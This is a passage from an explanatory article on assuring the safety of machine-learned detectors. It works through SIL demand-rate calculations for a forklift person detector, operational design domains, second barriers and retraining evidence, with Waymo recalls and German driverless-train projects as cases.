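Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the duties for safety components of products apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the supporting standards were late. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the European standard on logging as still being drafted in August 2025, and the one on transparency as awaiting approval. In the negotiations on this proposal, legislators also discussed leaving AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers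 planning a release for 2027 or later should therefore check the latest consolidated text of the Act for the date and its treatment of machinery. The Machinery Regulation's rules will apply before either date.

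## Setting operating limits and keeping the claim valid after release

A detector that falls short of the limit for one job may meet it for an easier one. Engineers can calculate how much easier the job has to be, because the hourly failure rate depends on only a few quantities:

demand rate × miss rate × chance that the second barrier fails ≤ hourly limit.

A second barrier is anything that can still prevent the harm after the detector has missed somebody. Without one, the third factor is 1.

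Suppose a person detector has got through 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, so testers can claim a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the upper end of SIL 2, and for simplicity the detector may use all of it. Then

highest demand rate = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.01 an hour,

or one demand per 100 hours. That is about 88 a year, so the function is still in high-demand mode. The detector would qualify for an automated store that somebody enters every four or five days to free a jammed pallet. The busy warehouse, at ten demands an hour, has 1,000 times too many. The CityPersons network that missed 8.7 per cent of pedestrians would qualify for only about one demand in ten years.

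Each common restriction on deployment makes up for a particular shortfall:

| Shortfall | Restriction | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Too many demands for the miss rate | keep people and machines apart | lowers the demand rate |
| Poor results, or no tests, in some condition | narrower ODD | lowers the miss rate |
| Too little time to recognise a person and brake | lower speed | lowers the miss rate |
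| Detector cannot meet the limit alone | physical barrier or human supervisor | adds a second barrier |
| Detector is sometimes unsure | automatic stop on doubt | turns some misses into stops |
| Not enough testing for a strict limit | lower SIL claim | raises the hourly limit |
| Test results apply to one version only | weights frozen after approval | keeps the miss rate valid |

A manufacturer can choose the lower SIL only if the risk analysis supports it, for instance because the forklift now moves too slowly to cause serious injury or because another safeguard provides part of the protection. At SIL 1 the example detector could face one demand every ten hours, but at SIL 3 only one every 1,000 hours.

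Lower speed also gives the detector more time. The forklift needs five metres to stop from 13 km/h but only 1.5 metres from 6 km/h. If the detector can recognise people from 15 metres, it has 2.8 seconds to do so before braking must start at the higher speed, and about eight seconds at the lower one. The extra time does not help someone in a fire protection suit whom the detector misses at every distance.

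Narrowing the ODD can remove known weaknesses, but it adds no evidence. Suppose the detector had instead missed three people in the 30,000 encounters, all of them among the 3,000 in dim light. The 95 per cent limit on its miss rate would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which permits one demand per 258 hours. Excluding dim light leaves 27,000 encounters without a miss and raises the permitted rate to one demand per 111 hours. However, the developers chose this exclusion after seeing the results, so an assessor should ask for a new test in good light.

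### Adding a second barrier

Suppose the operator fences off the aisle and fits a gate that stops the forklift when someone opens it. One time in 100 the gate fails to do this, usually because somebody has propped it open. If these failures have nothing to do with the detector's misses, then

highest demand rate = 10⁻⁶ ÷ (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²) = 1 an hour.

The gate raises the permitted demand rate by a factor of 100. Ten demands an hour would still be too many unless the gate failed only once in 1,000 times.

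The relevant figure is how often the gate fails when the detector misses someone, which may be higher than its average failure rate. If the night shift works in dim light and also tends to prop the gate open, the gate might be open for one in ten of the detector's misses. The permitted rate then drops to one demand every ten hours. Testers who examine the gate and the detector separately would not notice this correlation.

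### Detecting the edge of the ODD

Excluding dim light reduces the miss rate only if the forklift actually stops working in dim light. Suppose the detector misses everyone outside its ODD, and let e be the share of demands that occur there without the system noticing. The failure rate is then approximately

demand rate × (miss rate inside the ODD + e).

If the detector's miss rate is 10⁻⁴, one such demand in 10,000 doubles the failure rate and halves the permitted demand rate. The check on the ODD therefore has to be about as reliable as the detector.

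Checking that a system is within its operating limits is difficult if the check also relies on machine learning. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a freeway, but recognising fog takes computer vision, which makes mistakes. Programs that look for unfamiliar objects can also fail because a network learns only the features it needed for its training task. If it learned to separate people from pallets by their outline, it may mistake a person in a bulky suit for an ordinary pallet.

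Engineers can avoid much of this problem by choosing limits that simple instruments can measure. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a network that checks photographs of welds. Its ODD specifies the image brightness and allows a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most five millimetres. For a forklift, a light meter, a speed limiter and a locked gate can enforce limits on lighting, speed and access. "No people crouching behind pallets" would be useless as an ODD limit because enforcing it would itself require a good person detector.

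The system also has to respond correctly once it notices the problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the American road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The interim restriction is easier to trust than a retrained network because it does not depend on a car judging the depth of the water.

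California also lets local emergency officials restrict where autonomous vehicles operate. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026, these officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of being notified (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

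### Stopping on doubt

Stopping a forklift whenever its detector has low confidence turns some misses into delays. If this caught 90 per cent of the misses, the example detector could be allowed one demand every ten hours. The three monitors tested on the runway network cut uncaught errors by only 48 per cent, which would allow one demand every 52 hours. Many dangerous misses would not trigger a stop, because the network reports an empty aisle with high confidence.

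Frequent stops can also make a system useless. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a simulated train that reads signals with a neural network. Without additional safeguards, the train scored 100 per cent for safety because it always stopped for a signal that the network misread as a stop signal, and never reached one that the network could read correctly. With a program that knew where the signals were and stopped the train if the network failed to find one, the best safety score was 82.8 per cent. The train could still run past a signal when the network overlooked a stop.

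Stopping is not always safe, either. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of driverless cars stuck at railway crossings and halted at junctions during a power cut. A forklift can usually stop where it is, but a car may first have to drive to a safe place, which requires working perception.

### Credit for human supervision

A human supervisor is a second barrier only if there is time to act. If a supervisor takes three seconds to react, as Pai assumed for pilots, a forklift at 13 km/h travels 11 metres before it begins to brake and another five while stopping. To avoid hitting a person the detector has missed, the supervisor would have to notice them at least 16 metres ahead without any warning.

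If the supervisor catches half of the example detector's misses, the detector's permitted rate rises from one demand per 100 hours to one per 50. Even a 50% success rate is hard to justify, because supervisors would get no practice and their employer would have no record of how they perform. At one demand per 100 hours and a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, a forklift's detector misses someone once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. Staged misses could supply some evidence if the supervisors did not expect them.

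Remote help is slower still. California requires companies to answer calls from police and other emergency services within 30 seconds, but a car at 70 mph travels more than 900 metres in that time. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove into a freeway construction zone at about that speed: "No one was picking up." Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped, or keep other cars away from the same place, but an assessor should give them no credit for preventing a collision within seconds. A trained driver in the car can brake much sooner, and an operator watching a tank that takes ten minutes to overflow has time to check the reading and close a valve.

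### Widening the limits in stages

Failure-free service can justify more demands. After N encounters without a miss, the miss rate is at most 3/N at 95 per cent confidence, so the permitted demand rate is the hourly limit multiplied by N/3. To double it, the fleet needs another N encounters. At the permitted rate, these take

N ÷ (limit × N / 3) = 3 ÷ limit = 3 million hours,

however large N is. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts running day and night could therefore double its demand rate every four months. Going from one demand per 100 hours to ten an hour takes ten doublings, or 3.4 years. If each forklift works 2,000 hours a year, it takes 15 years.

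This takes as long as a SIL 3 test at ten demands an hour, but the forklifts do useful work throughout. The people around them bear some of the risk. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would miss about three people during the first doubling. Repeated reviews do not weaken the 95 per cent confidence if the operator never relaxes the limits after a miss, because a detector reaches each stage only by passing all the earlier ones.

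This works only when the new demands resemble the old ones. The existing evidence still applies if ten times as many people use the same aisles, but a new warehouse or a night shift needs its own evidence. Before the first stage, developers can run the detector on real sensor data during normal operation without letting it control anything. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) calls this shadow mode.

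California's rules for driverless cars have three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case. Under the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 17,000 miles or so. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, that is 9 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, 90 times the SIL 1 limit. The mileage can reveal gross faults, but nearly all the evidence for a stricter claim has to come from the safety case.

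### What to record and when to stop

Operators need to record the number of demands as well as hours or miles, because a forklift that met nobody for a month provides no evidence about its detector. For each demand, they should keep the sensor data, the detector's output, the conditions and the version of the weights. They also need a way to find misses that hurt nobody. A conventional laser scanner can help, because operators can log a miss whenever the scanner stops the forklift for a person the camera-based detector had not reported.

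The California DMV requires reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. These reports cover both dangerous behaviour and excessive stopping, but not how often a car met each kind of situation. Without that number, nobody can calculate a failure rate for roadworks, for example, from the incidents reported there.

The operator should decide before release which events will halt the service. A forklift should stop work at once if it leaves its ODD without detecting it, if its scanner or gate fails, or if the weights do not match the approved version. A single miss ends the zero-failure claim, and with one miss in 30,000 encounters, the permitted rate falls from one demand per 100 hours to about one per 160 hours, assuming the testers planned for this possibility. If a second miss occurs in the same kind of situation, the operator should exclude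 that situation until developers understand the cause, because a systematic failure will recur.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo widened its ODD step by step. It had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public there in November 2025, Paoletto reports. That month, the state also expanded Waymo's permitted area, which had covered parts of the Bay Area and mainly the city of Los Angeles, to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. By November 2026, Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

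Cars then failed repeatedly in construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in April and May in which cars drove past ramp closure signs or between cones. It attributes these events to the cars failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | one car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
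| 19 April | five more do the same |
| from 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | new software begins to reach the 3,871 recalled vehicles |
| 25 June | freeway driving begins to resume |
| 5 November | three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 |
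| 11 November | California bars driverless freeway driving |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed freeway lanes |

The first event did not trigger a restriction, although the single flooded road did on the same day. A rule excluding construction zones after one incursion might have prevented the five incursions on 19 April.

Little statistical evidence supported the return to service. Even if no car had entered a closed lane between 25 June and 5 November, those 133 days would support only a claim of at most one incursion every 44 days across the fleet. Waymo could have counted closures instead, but its cars would have to handle 3,000 in a row correctly to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

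After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway service outside California. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall and a second one, over police hand signals, together covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist in the car, a return to an earlier stage. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for a decision.

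### Evidence after retraining

Strictly, the failure-free count restarts at zero when the model's weights change. Much of the other evidence still applies. The demand rate, the gate's reliability and the log of situations describe the warehouse and its equipment, so they stay valid as long as neither changes.

Replaying recorded encounters can also carry over part of the claim about misses. The new version misses a person either because the old one would have missed them too or because it has lost an ability the old one had, so

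new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of people the old version detects and the new one misses.

Testers can measure the last term without labelling images, by counting the encounters where only the old version reported a person. If 30,000 recordings contain none, the term is at most 10⁻⁴. The limit on the new miss rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the permitted demand rate halves to one per 200 hours. If 300,000 recordings contained none, the permitted rate would be one per 110 hours. Each of the two terms has 95 per cent confidence, so the limit on their sum has at least 90 per cent. This method can preserve an old claim but cannot improve on it. It also requires recordings that the developers have not used for training or for choosing between versions.

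A successful replay is also weak evidence that retraining has fixed the fault that prompted it, so that fault needs its own test, as Waymo's record with school buses shows. In some cases its cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed that the new version did better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin nevertheless counted five more incidents that month, and asked the company to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In December, Waymo issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026.

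In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after the update, but that period was also longer and the fleet had grown, so the count alone does not prove the update was useless. A rate per stopped school bus would settle whether the update worked, but calculating it requires counting every bus for which the cars stopped correctly.

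Freezing the weights keeps the existing evidence applicable but prevents the component from adapting. The National Academies consider continual improvement necessary wherever new kinds of objects keep appearing, as they do on public roads. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining after conditions have changed also means revising the operational design domain (ODD), which is slow and expensive. A workable compromise is to collect new cases in service, retrain at planned intervals, and give each version its own assessment and a period in shadow mode before it takes over.

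### Driverless trains in Germany

The German research project safe.trAIn, which ended on 31 March 2025, tried to build such a process for a driverless regional train that would use a learned detector to find obstacles on the track. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) explains the plan, in which developers repeat the safety assessment as they retrain the model. MLOps is the practice of managing machine-learned models from training through to operation. Zeller and Schnitzer, both of Siemens, report the outcome.

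The project listed 22 concerns specific to AI, such as wrong labels, poor robustness and an inadequate ODD. For each relevant one, the safety case had to show that developers had reduced the problem sufficiently. The project found suitable methods for many of them, but could not demonstrate success for four:

- the difference between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare cases
- uncertainty in the model's output
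- changes in the input data after release

The last three all require a reliable monitor during operation, which is also what makes an ODD limit hard to enforce. The project did not address uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting changes in the data, but the project did not apply them to its train. Its concept for driverless operation got as far as validation in a virtual test field, according to *safe train* by DIN, the German standards body that took part in the project.

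AutomatedTrain, another German project, has put automated driving on two real trains for a much easier job. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* limits automated driving to moving trains without passengers to and from their parking tracks, at no more than 40 km/h. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs 88 metres to stop from that speed, compared with almost 800 metres from 120 km/h. The European Train Control System, a conventional signalling system, keeps trains apart, so the obstacle detector does not have to prevent collisions between them.

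Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook* (2026) states that the independent assessor TÜV Süd reviewed phases 1 to 5 of the railway development process, which run from the concept to the requirements and architecture. Validation and acceptance of the finished system come in later phases. This safety assessment is narrower than the claim by Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility, quoted in Global Railway Review, that the project shows fully automated driving on open railways to be feasible.
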